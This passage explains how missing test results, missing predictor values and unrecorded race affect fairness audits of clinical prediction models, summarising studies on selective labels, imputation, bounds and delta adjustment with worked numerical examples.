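P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1)

If doctors decide whom to test using only recorded features, the outcomes of untested patients are missing at random (MAR). To predict those outcomes, developers also need some tested patients of every kind. If doctors never test people without fever, the data contain no information about infections without fever, and the model can only extrapolate from patients with fever. When doctors also respond to signs that aren't in the record, tested patients are sicker than untested patients with the same recorded features, and the model overestimates the risk of the untested.

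Restricting an audit to people with known outcomes is also risky. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved that, in settings such as lending, there may be no disparity among these people even when there is one in the whole population. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Every creditworthy person with a known outcome was therefore accepted, so the true positive rate among people with known outcomes is 100% in every group. The same happened in the earlier example where doctors tested only flagged patients.

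Auditors can instead predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors then enter the comparison. Let u be the untested share of a group and e the average amount by which the predictions overstate illness among its untested patients. Valdrighi and colleagues show that for a comparison of how common the outcome is,

measured gap = true gap + (u<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub>)

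If 60% of each group is untested, and the predictions for untested patients are right on average for group 1 but 5 percentage points too low for group 2, the measured gap between the groups is off by 3 percentage points. An auditor cannot observe these prediction errors without outcomes for the untested patients.

### Estimating the missing results step by step

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to use data from untested patients without counting them all as healthy. Their four-step method adapts expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model.

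1. Train a first model on tested patients. Train a second one to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, q, from their features and group.
2. Give every patient a provisional label Q. For tested patients this is the test result, and for untested patients it is the first model's current estimate of their risk.
3. Refit the first model on all patients, choosing scores S that minimise loss(Q, S) + Q × loss(L, q × S), where loss(a, b) is the penalty for predicting b when the label is a.
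4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

The first part of the loss pulls each score towards the provisional label. The second uses the fact that a recorded case must be both ill and tested, which has probability q × S. For an untested patient L is 0, so this part lowers the score, most of all for the kinds of patients doctors usually test. If an untested patient has a provisional label of 30%, one round lowers the best-fitting score to about 24% when q is 80%, but only to 29% when q is 10%. Chang and Wiens intend this difference to offset the bias of a model trained on the recorded labels, which scores patients too low where doctors rarely test. Tested patients with similar features keep the scores from falling further in each round. Positive results count in both parts of the loss, so the final scores are better for ranking patients than for estimating probabilities.

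In the main simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients and were twice as likely to test patients from the group in which the disease was half as common. Counting untested patients as negative gave a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for the simpler remedy of training only on tested patients. The simpler remedy ranked patients best in a typical run, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst run, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had smaller differences between the groups. Training on tested patients was good enough when doctors tested most patients, but every method left large differences between the groups when doctors tested very few.

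Chang and Wiens also used data from 5,301 intensive care patients in an older version of the Boston database. About 90% had a blood culture, so they could treat the recorded sepsis labels as true and hide some of them according to invented testing policies. In the main comparison, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels, but three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between Black and white patients. An AUC of 0.62 is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so this experiment provides little evidence about how the method would perform with a clinically useful model.

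The method relies on the same causal assumptions as the earlier work. Given the features, a patient's group must affect testing but not illness, and no unrecorded sign may affect both testing and illness.

### Adding medical knowledge about the untested

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for signs that doctors see and records lack. They give each patient a hidden term Z and assume that

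- the risk score is r = b·X + Z;
- the chance of disease is σ(r), where the function σ converts any number into a probability;
- the chance of a test is σ(αr + d·X).

Here α measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and d represents other influences on testing, such as age rules or poor access to care. Because Z affects both illness and testing, the true outcome is missing not at random (MNAR). The data alone barely constrain such a model, since the untested patients could include many ill people or none.

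Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two pieces of outside knowledge. The prevalence constraint uses public health statistics to fix the share of the whole population that has the disease. The expertise constraint assumes that at least one feature affects testing only through disease risk. Height, for example, might affect a person's chance of cancer, but doctors would not otherwise consider it when ordering a test. In simulations, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and accurate.

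The researchers applied the method to breast cancer in 54,746 women up to age 45 in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%. These figures imply that about 1% of the women without a mammogram had cancer, but the records showed only 0.05%.

Some of the untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the risk estimates. Among these women, 4.1% of those in the fifth with the highest estimated risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth. The estimates of Z were also higher for women with a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had kept out of the model. Without the prevalence constraint, the model's risk estimates rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what is known about the disease. This happened because the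 few younger women who had mammograms were at unusually high risk.

These checks make the estimates plausible but do not establish the true rate among the untested, because the women who returned may differ from those who did not. The 2% figure came from national statistics, so it would be misleading if the women who joined the project were healthier than average.

The model also estimated that women at high genetic risk were tested less than their risk warranted, probably because their doctors did not have the genetic information. Its estimates suggested that Black and Asian women were undertested too, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

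### The range of possible error rates

An auditor who distrusts all these assumptions can use bounds instead, as Fogliato and colleagues did for undetected reoffenders. Suppose doctors tested 400 of the 1,000 patients in a group.

| | Tested, positive | Tested, negative | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 288 | 540 |

Among tested patients, the model missed 12 of 60 cases, a false negative rate of 20%. Counting all untested patients as healthy gives the same rate. The rate for the whole group could be as low as 10% (12 of 120 cases) if all 60 untested patients flagged by the model are ill and the other 540 are healthy. It could be as high as 92% (552 of 600 cases) if those 60 are healthy and the other 540 are ill.

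The upper figure is clinically implausible, and a modest assumption excludes it. Suppose untested patients are ill no more often than tested patients with the same flag status. Then at most 48% of the 60 untested patients who were flagged are ill (about 29), and at most 4% of the 540 who were not (about 22). The false negative rate then lies between 13.5% and 41%. If the rates of illness are exactly equal, which is the MAR assumption given the flag, the false negative rate is 30%. The audit of tested patients gives a lower figure because doctors tested flagged patients more often, and so found more of the cases that the model had flagged.

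Knowing the prevalence also narrows the range of possible rates. If public health data showed that 80 of the 1,000 patients were ill, only 20 of the untested patients would be ill, and the rate would lie between 15% and 40%.

The assumption that the untested are no sicker than the tested is reasonable when doctors test the most worrying patients first. It still holds if doctors undertest group 2 only by demanding stronger signs of illness before testing, because the untested members of that group are healthier on average than the tested ones. It fails when something other than risk keeps ill people from being tested, such as the cost of reaching a clinic, symptoms doctors do not recognise, or an unmeasured genetic risk. If 60 of the 540 unflagged untested patients were ill, along with 29 of the 60 flagged ones, the model would have missed 48% of cases, which is outside the range, so an auditor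 may need a looser assumption for an undertested group than for the comparison group.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) generalise this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. The analyst sets limits on how much the outcome rate can differ between selected and unselected people with the same features, and their method calculates the resulting bounds on error rates and other measures. The limits can come from a related outcome known for everyone, such as patients' later health, or from the chance assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient decision-makers.

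They also calculate a breakdown level, the difference between selected and unselected people at which a disparity would disappear. In data from an Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes, and the breakdown level was how far rejected applicants would have to differ from accepted ones for that gap to disappear. In the worked example, if doctors tested everyone in a second group and the model missed 25% of cases there, it would seem to work better for the first group, where it appears to miss 20%. But if the first group's untested patients are ill a third as often as tested patients with the same flag, the model misses 25% of cases in that group too. If they are ill more often than that, the model works worse for the first group.

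Bounds can also show which outcomes are worth collecting. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which derives bounds on a model's worst losses, proposes ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. In the example, learning that 20 of the 60 flagged untested patients were ill would leave a range of 15% to 89%. Learning that 15 of the 540 others were ill would narrow it to between 20% and 36%. A hospital could estimate how many of the 540 were ill by testing some of them or having clinicians read their charts.

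### Choosing between algorithms and moving them to new hospitals

Regulators may want to know whether a hospital could replace its algorithm with a fairer one that is just as accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this question in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They use a frontier, the set of results where no other algorithm can improve accuracy for one group, accuracy for the other, or fairness without making another of the three worse. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the two groups are in the share of patients flagged.

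Their test fills in each missing label with the current algorithm's decision. In the example, the 60 flagged untested patients would count as ill and the other 540 as healthy. This is the most favourable assumption for the current algorithm, because changing any of these labels would add an error for it and either add the same error for a rival or remove one. So if a rival is more accurate for both groups under this assumption, it is more accurate for both whatever the missing labels are. When a better algorithm exists by this standard, Liu and colleagues can construct one without widening the gap between the groups' flagged shares.

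That is a strong guarantee, and it requires no assumption about why doctors tested some patients and not others. It holds partly because the flagged share does not depend on the true outcomes, so it does not extend to comparisons of false negative rates. Liu and colleagues need the MAR assumption to locate the frontier exactly. They have not yet published applications to real data.

When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, its patients may also differ from those on whom the developers evaluated it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's average error in a new hospital that has no outcome data yet. The method uses the tested patients in the old hospital to predict the model's error for each kind of patient, then averages these predictions over the new hospital's patients. It then corrects the average using the model's actual errors on the tested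 patients, giving more weight to kinds of patients who were rarely tested or who are more common in the new hospital.

They need four assumptions. Testing must depend only on recorded features, and the same features must imply the same risk in the old and new hospitals. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and the old hospital must have enough patients like those in the new one.

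Ulichney and Coston used American intensive care records, with one hospital as the source and three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes and the testing, their method had the least bias in all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for selective testing, or only for the different patients, could be far off. The researchers then used real laboratory results. For one of these, a blood marker of heart failure called BNP, correcting only for selective testing gave a much lower estimate of error in two of the hospitals than their method did. The true outcomes of the untested patients are unknown, so nobody can say which estimate was right. In a separate simulation where an unrecorded factor affected both testing and illness, all the methods, including theirs, were biased.

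### When treatment hides the outcome

A doctor can test an untested patient later, but some outcomes can never be observed. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors and families may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. Once the patient dies, no one can find out whether they would have woken up. If developers record all such deaths as failures to recover, the model partly learns to predict decisions to withdraw life support.

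In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 of these patients from one centre. It was unknown whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. The researchers evaluated models separately on patients with known outcomes, using those outcomes, and on the rest, using the experts' average estimates.

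Two of the models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For patients with hidden outcomes, one model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by only 5. The model that disagreed with the experts had learned only from patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom recovered, and it gave the other patients high chances of recovery as well. The model that agreed with the experts did so by lowering its predictions for everyone. Its average squared error on known outcomes was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every patient.

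An auditor who looked only at the AUC on known outcomes would see no difference between these models. This matters for fairness if doctors limit treatment more often in one group, because the known outcomes then represent that group less well. But agreement with experts is a weaker standard than agreement with outcomes, because the experts could not see what would have happened either and may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

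## Experiments on missing clinical values and imputation

A model has to score every patient, including those who never had one of the laboratory tests it uses as a predictor. Developers usually impute the missing values, meaning they fill them in with estimates, and choose an imputation method by how well the resulting model performs overall. Overall performance is a poor guide to fairness because two methods can perform equally well overall but give very different results for a minority group.

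### Why values go missing and what a gap can predict

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which medical care leaves more gaps in one group's records:

- **Access.** Patients whose insurance does not cover an annual check-up have no results from one.
- **Guidelines.** Doctors order a test when they see the symptoms that researchers found in the group they studied. Patients whose disease looks different do not get the test.
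- **Suspicion.** Doctors order or record a test only when they expect an abnormal result, often because of something the record lacks, such as how unwell the patient looks.

In the first two cases, the values can be missing at random (MAR) if the dataset includes the patient's group and symptoms. In the third, they are missing not at random (MNAR).

Staff also monitor some patients more often than others. *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) studied 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV hospital database, and adjusted for severity of illness and other demographic differences. In the first 24 hours of intensive care, staff recorded blood pressure an average of 34.2 times for white patients, 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients. Patients over 65 had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 against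 9.7) but fewer laboratory tests.

The racial differences are small. One or two fewer readings out of 34 will rarely leave a model without a value, though the latest value may be slightly older. The direction of the difference also varies by measurement. In the MIMIC-IV data that El Mir and colleagues cite, staff checked blood sugar more often in Black and Hispanic patients.

Because clinicians watch the sickest patients most closely, the pattern of measurement can predict outcomes. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict death in intensive care within the next 12 hours from how often staff took measurements, without the results. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the results and 0.86 for one that used both.

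### Filling the gaps in a small table

The common methods for handling missing values are easiest to compare on a small example, here eight invented patients. Three have no result for HbA1c, a test of average blood sugar. A result of 6.5% or more usually indicates diabetes.

| Patient | Group | Age | HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 5.4% |
| B | 1 | 50 | 5.8% |
| C | 1 | 60 | 6.2% |
| D | 1 | 70 | missing |
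| E | 2 | 40 | 6.4% |
| F | 2 | 60 | 7.2% |
| G | 2 | 50 | missing |
| H | 2 | 70 | missing |

*Complete-case analysis* drops patients D, G and H. That leaves three patients in group 1, two in group 2 and nobody aged 70. The remaining patients are a representative sample of all eight only if the values are missing completely at random (MCAR).

*Mean imputation* gives all three patients the average of the recorded values and also assumes MCAR. *Group-mean imputation* gives each patient the average for their group. It assumes only that the gaps are random within each group, a simple form of MAR.

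Both methods ignore age, although HbA1c in the table rises by 0.4 percentage points for every ten years of age. *Regression imputation* uses such patterns to predict each missing value.

| Method | Patient D | Patient G | Patient H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Group mean | 5.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Regression on age | 7.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Regression on age and group | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

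Patient G appears to have diabetes under the two methods that use group and not under the other two.

*Multiple imputation by chained equations* (MICE) extends regression imputation to tables with gaps in several columns. If some blood pressures were missing too, it would work like this:

1. Fill every gap with a rough value, such as the column's median.
2. Remove the rough HbA1c values. Predict HbA1c from all the other columns, using patients who have a result, and fill each gap with a random draw from the range of likely values.
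3. Do the same for blood pressure, using the new HbA1c values. Repeat the cycle about ten times.
4. Run the whole process again until there are, say, ten completed tables. Train a model on each and average the predictions.

The random draws preserve the natural spread of the data, and the differences between the ten tables reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. MICE normally assumes that values are missing at random (MAR) given the columns in the table, so statisticians advise including any column that might explain why values are missing.

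With *missingness indicators*, the developer fills each gap with a fixed number, here zero, and adds a column that equals 1 when the test is missing. A linear model learns to add w points to the score for each percentage point of HbA1c and b points for a missing test. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, explain that this is the same as filling every gap with b/w. If w is 0.5 and b is 3, the model treats every untested patient as having an HbA1c of 6.0%.

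Some *decision trees* accept missing values directly. At each branch, the algorithm sends patients without a value to whichever side gives better predictions, so a rule might be "HbA1c of 6.5% or more, or missing".

Indicators and trees of this kind do not require data to be MCAR or MAR, but they do assume that missingness will have the same relationship to the outcome when the hospital uses the model as it did in the training data. That relationship must also be the same in each group, unless the model can take group into account. Suppose that untested patients in group 1 mostly seemed well to their doctors, and 2% of them fall ill, while those in group 2 mostly live far from a clinic, and 8% fall ill. If the two groups of untested patients are the same size and have the same values for the other predictors, a model without group as a predictor gives all of them a risk of 5%.

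### Dropping incomplete patients from an audit

Developers can sometimes safely train a regression on only the patients with complete records. According to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, this complete-case regression is unbiased if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the outcome and the model has the right form. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) adds that this can hold even when the chance depends on the missing predictor itself, which makes the data MNAR. Complete-case regression can fail under MAR if the chance depends on the outcome.

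Dropping patients with missing values is more likely to bias an audit than a regression. A regression estimates the risk for patients with given characteristics, whereas an error rate is an average over all the patients in the data, so it can shift when dropping some of them changes the mix. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* warns that complete-case analysis guarantees unbiased estimates of a test's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and specificity only if values are missing completely at random (MCAR). A developer could therefore train a sound model on complete cases and then misjudge its error rates by auditing it on complete cases too.

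For example, suppose that 40% of patients in group 2 are severely ill, and that a model makes the wrong prediction for 30% of them and for 10% of the others in the group. Its error rate for the group is 18%. If staff run more tests on severely ill patients, those patients might make up 60% of the complete cases, and an auditor who used only complete cases would calculate an error rate of 22%. If group 1 has full records and a true error rate of 18%, the auditor would report a gap of four percentage points that does not exist.

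Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, calculated how large such a mistake can be. They define the fairness gap as the absolute difference between two groups' average prediction errors, and proved that, with high probability,

|true gap − estimated gap| ≤ sum over both groups of (distance + sampling error)

The distance is the largest difference between any kind of patient's share of the complete cases and that kind's share of the whole group. In the example, it is 0.2 for group 2 because severely ill patients make up 60% of one and 40% of the other, so the audit could have been wrong by up to 20 percentage points even with unlimited data. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) likewise explains that if records are missing systematically, error rates calculated from the remaining records stay wrong however many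 there are.

An auditor can remove the distance by weighting each complete case by the inverse of its chance of being complete. In the example, each severely ill patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.6 and each other patient a weight of 0.6/0.4, which restores the correct error rate of 18%. The auditor needs no weights under MCAR and can estimate them from the recorded data under MAR. Under MNAR, the weights depend on unrecorded values. Zhang and Long warn that badly estimated weights can give a worse result than using none.

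The sampling error depends mostly on the group with fewer complete cases. Zhang and Long also proved a lower bound, which shows that even perfect weights leave some error of this kind. With the correct weights, there is some chance, though possibly only about 0.5%, that the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by at least

(1/24) × √(σ<sub>0</sub>²/n<sub>0</sub> + σ<sub>1</sub>²/n<sub>1</sub>)

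where n is a group's number of complete cases and σ² is the variance of its weighted errors. If both groups have the same σ but one has 100 complete cases and the other 1,000, the smaller group accounts for ten-elevenths of the sum under the root. Adding patients to the larger group would hardly help.

The upper bound helps explain where errors come from, but it is too loose to use as a margin of error. In the simplest case, data are MCAR, each group has 1,000 complete cases and the model is a single cut-off on one measurement. Even then, the bound on the error in the estimated gap is about 37 percentage points at 95% confidence. An ordinary confidence interval for one fixed model would extend only a few points either way. The bound is much wider partly because it has to hold for every possible cut-off at once.

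### Why imputing before training can harm fairness

Imputation keeps every patient in the data, but it can introduce disparities of its own. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, identify three ways this happens when developers fill in missing values before training a model.

Imputation may be less accurate for one group. Even if values are MCAR within each group, the best single fill value has average squared errors that differ between the groups by

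|(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>)² + (v<sub>0</sub> − v<sub>1</sub>)|

where p is a group's share of all the missing values, m is its mean and v its variance. Suppose one group has an average HbA1c of 5.8% and nine-tenths of the gaps, and the other has an average of 6.8% and one-tenth. The best fill value is 5.9%, which is 0.1 points from the first group's average and 0.9 points from the second's. Imputing each group separately would remove this part of the difference, although if one group's values vary more than the other's, its estimates will still be less accurate.

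A hospital may also fill in missing values differently from the developer. If the developer used the average from its own training data and does not disclose that average, the hospital has to use another number. The model can then treat patient groups unequally even if it treated them equally in training. Jeong, Wang and Calmon proved an upper limit on the extra disparity that depends on the share of patients with missing values in each group and on how much the two sets of filled-in data differ.

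The third problem is that an imputation method suited to one type of model may be unsuitable for another. They proved that for some datasets, every imputation that allows one type of model to be both fair and accurate prevents another type from being both. A data team therefore cannot fill the gaps once and assume that any model trained on the result can be fair.

Feng and colleagues proved a related result. If the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome, imputation can hide that information. They constructed cases in which every possible imputation lowers the accuracy of the best model that satisfies a given limit on unequal odds. The loss can reach nearly 33 percentage points. They chose these extreme cases to show what can happen, so the results do not show the typical loss.

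### What deleting known values can prove

Researchers often test their methods by deleting values from complete data. Jeong, Wang and Calmon did this with COMPAS criminal justice data and census income data, deleting values at different rates in each group. They also used a survey of American high school students that already had many missing values. They compared their own collection of decision trees, which accepts missing values and penalises unfairness during training, with imputation followed by standard fairness methods.

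On the COMPAS data, their trees were more accurate than the alternatives at the same gap in false negative rates. On the income data, one older method did equally well when combined with mean imputation. On the school survey, that method achieved the smallest gap, but the trees were more accurate where larger gaps were acceptable. The best imputation method also depended on which fairness method followed it.

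Feng and colleagues created MCAR, MAR and MNAR versions of similar datasets. Adding missingness indicators made little difference in the first two but clearly improved accuracy in the MNAR versions, where missingness was more predictive of the outcome.

*An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias* removed whole records from a Canadian health survey in which one characteristic had an odds ratio of 1.55 in the full data. Under the simplest form of biased deletion, the estimate rose from 1.57 with 15% of observations removed to 1.66 with 95% removed.

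Because the researchers know the deleted values, they can measure exactly how much harm the deletion caused and how much of it a method corrected. One such experiment can disprove a claim that a method is always safe, but its result depends on the deletion rule, so it cannot show how often the same harm occurs in hospitals. For example, Jeong, Wang and Calmon chose deletion rates that produced clear disparities before any correction.

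In addition, researchers can delete only recorded values, so experiments on tested people cannot reveal whether untested people with otherwise identical records have different HbA1c levels.

### Simulated and real gaps in the same study

Jeanselme and colleagues ran a simulation and an experiment on hospital data with real missing values. They simulated 10,100 patients, of whom about 100 belonged to a marginalised group in which the disease presented differently. Each patient had two measurements. The first was always available, and the second could be missing according to one of the three processes described earlier. Only the marginalised group had missing values under the access and guideline processes, and only the majority had them under the suspicion process.

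They compared four methods: median imputation; MICE; MICE with the patient's group as an extra column ("Group MICE"); and Group MICE with missingness indicators. After applying each method, they trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and calculated its AUC for each group. They repeated this 100 times for each process.

When poor access caused the gaps, all four methods had similar AUCs for the whole population, but in the marginalised group Group MICE's AUC was about 0.1 higher than that of ordinary MICE. Ordinary MICE was better for the marginalised group when guidelines caused the gaps, and the comparison was inconclusive when suspicion caused them. Missingness indicators improved on Group MICE when the gaps came from suspicion but made results worse when they came from poor access.

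The usual advice to add columns that make MAR more plausible can therefore backfire. With so few patients in the marginalised group, an extra column may add more noise than information. The overall AUC hid these differences because the group made up only about 1% of the population.

The hospital experiment used 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III who had survived at least 24 hours in intensive care. The predictors were the latest results of 67 laboratory tests from that period, and the outcome was survival over the next seven days. Jeanselme and colleagues chose this outcome partly because deaths are less prone to misdiagnosis. They did not delete any test results to simulate missing data. Patients who died had 7.6 laboratory orders on the first day, compared with 5.7 for those who survived. Staff ordered somewhat fewer tests for Black, female and publicly insured patients, although the number of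 different tests hardly varied.

| Method | AUC for all patients |
|---|---|
| Group MICE with indicators | 0.786 |
| Median | 0.748 |
| MICE | 0.742 |
| Group MICE | 0.738 |

To see what this would mean for care, they assumed that the hospital could give priority to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The false negative rate was then the share of the patients who died who had not been given priority. MICE and Group MICE performed almost equally well overall, but MICE gave Black patients more priority, while Group MICE gave them less and doubled the gap in false negative rates to their disadvantage.

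A method that helped one group could harm another. Group MICE had the smallest gap in false negative rates between women and men but the largest gaps by ethnicity and insurance. Women received priority more often than men under every method, yet the model missed a larger share of the women who died than of the men who died. Publicly insured patients also received priority more often, and the model missed fewer of their deaths.

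No imputation method was best in every case. The simulation shows that the best choice can depend on why values are missing, and the hospital data show that the choice can change who gets priority. The researchers therefore recommend that developers report their assumptions and repeat the audit with several imputation methods. The exact figures for Black patients are less certain because the test set had about 3,600 patients, only those who died count towards the false negative rate, and Black patients made up just 6.5% of Shi and colleagues' sample from the same database.

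Indicators had the highest overall AUC in another hospital comparison. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters in Leuven, Belgium. Across 30,862 periods of catheter use, indicators reached an average AUC of 0.782, against 0.776 for median imputation and 0.768 for regression imputation. But the researchers caution that indicators may fail when recording habits change. If a hospital starts ordering a test routinely, a missing result no longer suggests the doctor saw no cause for concern. The researchers did not report results by patient group, so the comparison cannot show which method is fairest.

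### Predictors available only for some patients

Doctors order some tests, such as blood lactate (a marker of failing circulation), only when they suspect a problem, so the results are missing for half of all patients. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, studied what happens when a developer imputes the missing results.

Delord used 11,362 intensive care stays, in 5,752 of which staff had measured lactate on the first day. Of the patients with a lactate result, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others. The analysis had four steps:

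1. Train a basic model on the patients with a lactate result, using only predictors available for nearly everyone, such as age and heart rate.
2. Apply it to the patients without a lactate result. It predicted that 12.3% would die, an overestimate of 1.95 percentage points.
3. Train a second model that also uses lactate, and impute lactate for the patients who lack it from the basic predictors.
4. Apply the second model to those patients. It overestimated their risk by 2.00 percentage points.

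Imputation carried the error over almost unchanged, and Delord proved that this is expected. The imputed values and the second model both came from patients with a lactate result, who were sicker than other patients with the same basic predictors. In simulations, the error disappeared when testing depended only on predictors already in the model, but was about five percentage points when testing depended on other signs of disease.

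Developers can run this check without any new lactate tests, because they know which of the untested patients died. The check shows whether the imputed model's predictions are too high or too low on average, but it does not reveal the missing lactate values.

Delord's result matters for fairness whenever doctors test one group less often, although Delord did not compare demographic groups. If the model overestimates every untested patient's risk by two percentage points, and 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 are untested, it overestimates average risk by 0.6 points in group 1 and 1.4 points in group 2. Recalibrating the model on all patients together cannot remove an error that affects only untested patients, so Delord recommends recalibrating it separately for tested and untested patients.

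### Shifting imputed values until the conclusion changes

When values may be MNAR, an auditor can impute them under MAR and then ask how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. Statisticians call this delta adjustment. It is a simple pattern-mixture model, meaning that it describes patients with and without a value separately and makes an explicit assumption about how they differ:

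adjusted value = value imputed under MAR + δ

When the shift δ is 0, the data are missing at random (MAR). A negative δ means that untested patients have lower values than tested patients with the same records. The auditor chooses a range of values for δ, applies each one to one group's imputed values and recalculates the fairness measure each time. The tipping point is the δ at which the conclusion changes.

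Suppose a hospital plans to measure everyone's HbA1c and enrol people with 6.5% or more in a prevention programme. An auditor wants to know whether this rule would miss a larger share of the people who need the programme in group 2 than in group 1. In past records, the auditor finds 100 patients in each group who entered hospital with a complication of diabetes. All 100 in group 1 had an earlier HbA1c result, and 20 of those results were below 6.5%, so the false negative rate is 20%. In group 2, 60 patients had an earlier result, 12 of these results were below 6.5%, and the other 40 patients had no test.

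The auditor imputes the 40 missing values from age, group, other tests and the outcome. Using the outcome is acceptable here because the auditor is studying past patients, whereas a hospital scoring a new patient does not yet know it. Eight of the imputed values fall below 6.5%, so group 2's false negative rate is also 20%. The auditor then shifts all 40 values and counts again. (With multiple imputation, the auditor would do this in every completed table and average the results.)

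| Shift in HbA1c (percentage points) | Untested patients below 6.5% | False negative rate, group 2 | Gap from group 1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 5 of 40 | 17% | −3 |
| 0 | 8 of 40 | 20% | 0 |
| −0.2 | 11 of 40 | 23% | 3 |
| −0.4 | 15 of 40 | 27% | 7 |
| −0.6 | 19 of 40 | 31% | 11 |

If the auditor decided beforehand that a gap of more than five points counts as a disparity, the tipping point lies between −0.2 and −0.4. The finding of equal error rates therefore holds only if the untested patients' true values are at most slightly lower than the imputed ones. That assumption is not safe, because Black and white patients with the same score differed by 0.6 points in the study of the cost algorithm. With only 100 cases per group, chance could also produce a gap of seven points, so a real audit would need more patients and a confidence interval at each shift.

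The auditor has to judge what range of shifts to test, and could choose a narrow one to protect a favourable result. Reporting the tipping point makes this harder, because readers can decide whether such a shift is plausible. The audit can also report the extremes. The rule would miss 52% of cases in group 2 if all 40 untested patients were below 6.5%, and 12% if none were. If both groups have missing values, the auditor has to test combinations of shifts, one for each group.

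### Social causes and statistical repair

El Mir and colleagues argue that before using any of these methods, developers should find out how the data came about, with the help of nurses, social workers and patients. Otherwise, they say, imputation makes a dataset look complete while hiding the barriers that caused the gaps.

The simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues support part of this argument, because the best method for the marginalised group changed with the reason values were missing. Delta adjustment also depends on that reason. If doctors skipped HbA1c tests because patients seemed well, the shift applied to imputed values should be negative. If patients could not take time off work for the test, their values may be no lower than those of similar tested patients, and could be higher if they also missed treatment.

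But a social explanation is not enough to work out how large the shift should be. In the MIMIC-IV data, staff checked blood sugar 8% more often in patients who spoke English. Language barriers are a plausible reason, but the auditor still has to estimate the missing readings or, better, test some of the patients staff overlooked.

El Mir and colleagues' argument is stronger when whole periods of care are missing. They report that Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice, and that patients who do so have a higher risk of death over the following eight years. The hospital data used to train a model contain no later readings for these patients, and there may be few similar patients who stayed whose readings could be used to estimate the missing ones.

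## Audits with missing, late or guessed race and ethnicity

An auditor with good labels and complete predictors still needs to know which group each patient belongs to. American health records often lack race and ethnicity, so the auditor has to drop some patients, wait for the information or estimate it. Each choice can change the measured disparity, even if the model and all the other data stay the same.

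### An audit with race recorded in one case in eight

In prior authorization, an American health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The company Anterior makes software that reads the patient's documents and either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the software's output with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error.

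The researchers recorded a patient's race only if the patient's documents stated it, and in 6,226 cases (86.9%) they did not. These cases were left out of the racial comparison, which then had 757 cases of white patients and 164 of non-white patients. When the researchers compared women with men, or older with younger adults, they kept these cases and adjusted for race with "unknown" as a separate category. That preserves the sample size, but it treats thousands of people of different races as one group.

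The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients (about 11 errors) and 7.3% for white patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to +3.7 percentage points, just inside the five-point margin the company had chosen in advance. But the audit had only a 51% chance of detecting a true gap of five points, and the interval extended past the margin when the researchers adjusted for the insurer's guidelines and one other characteristic. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the result for race inconclusive.

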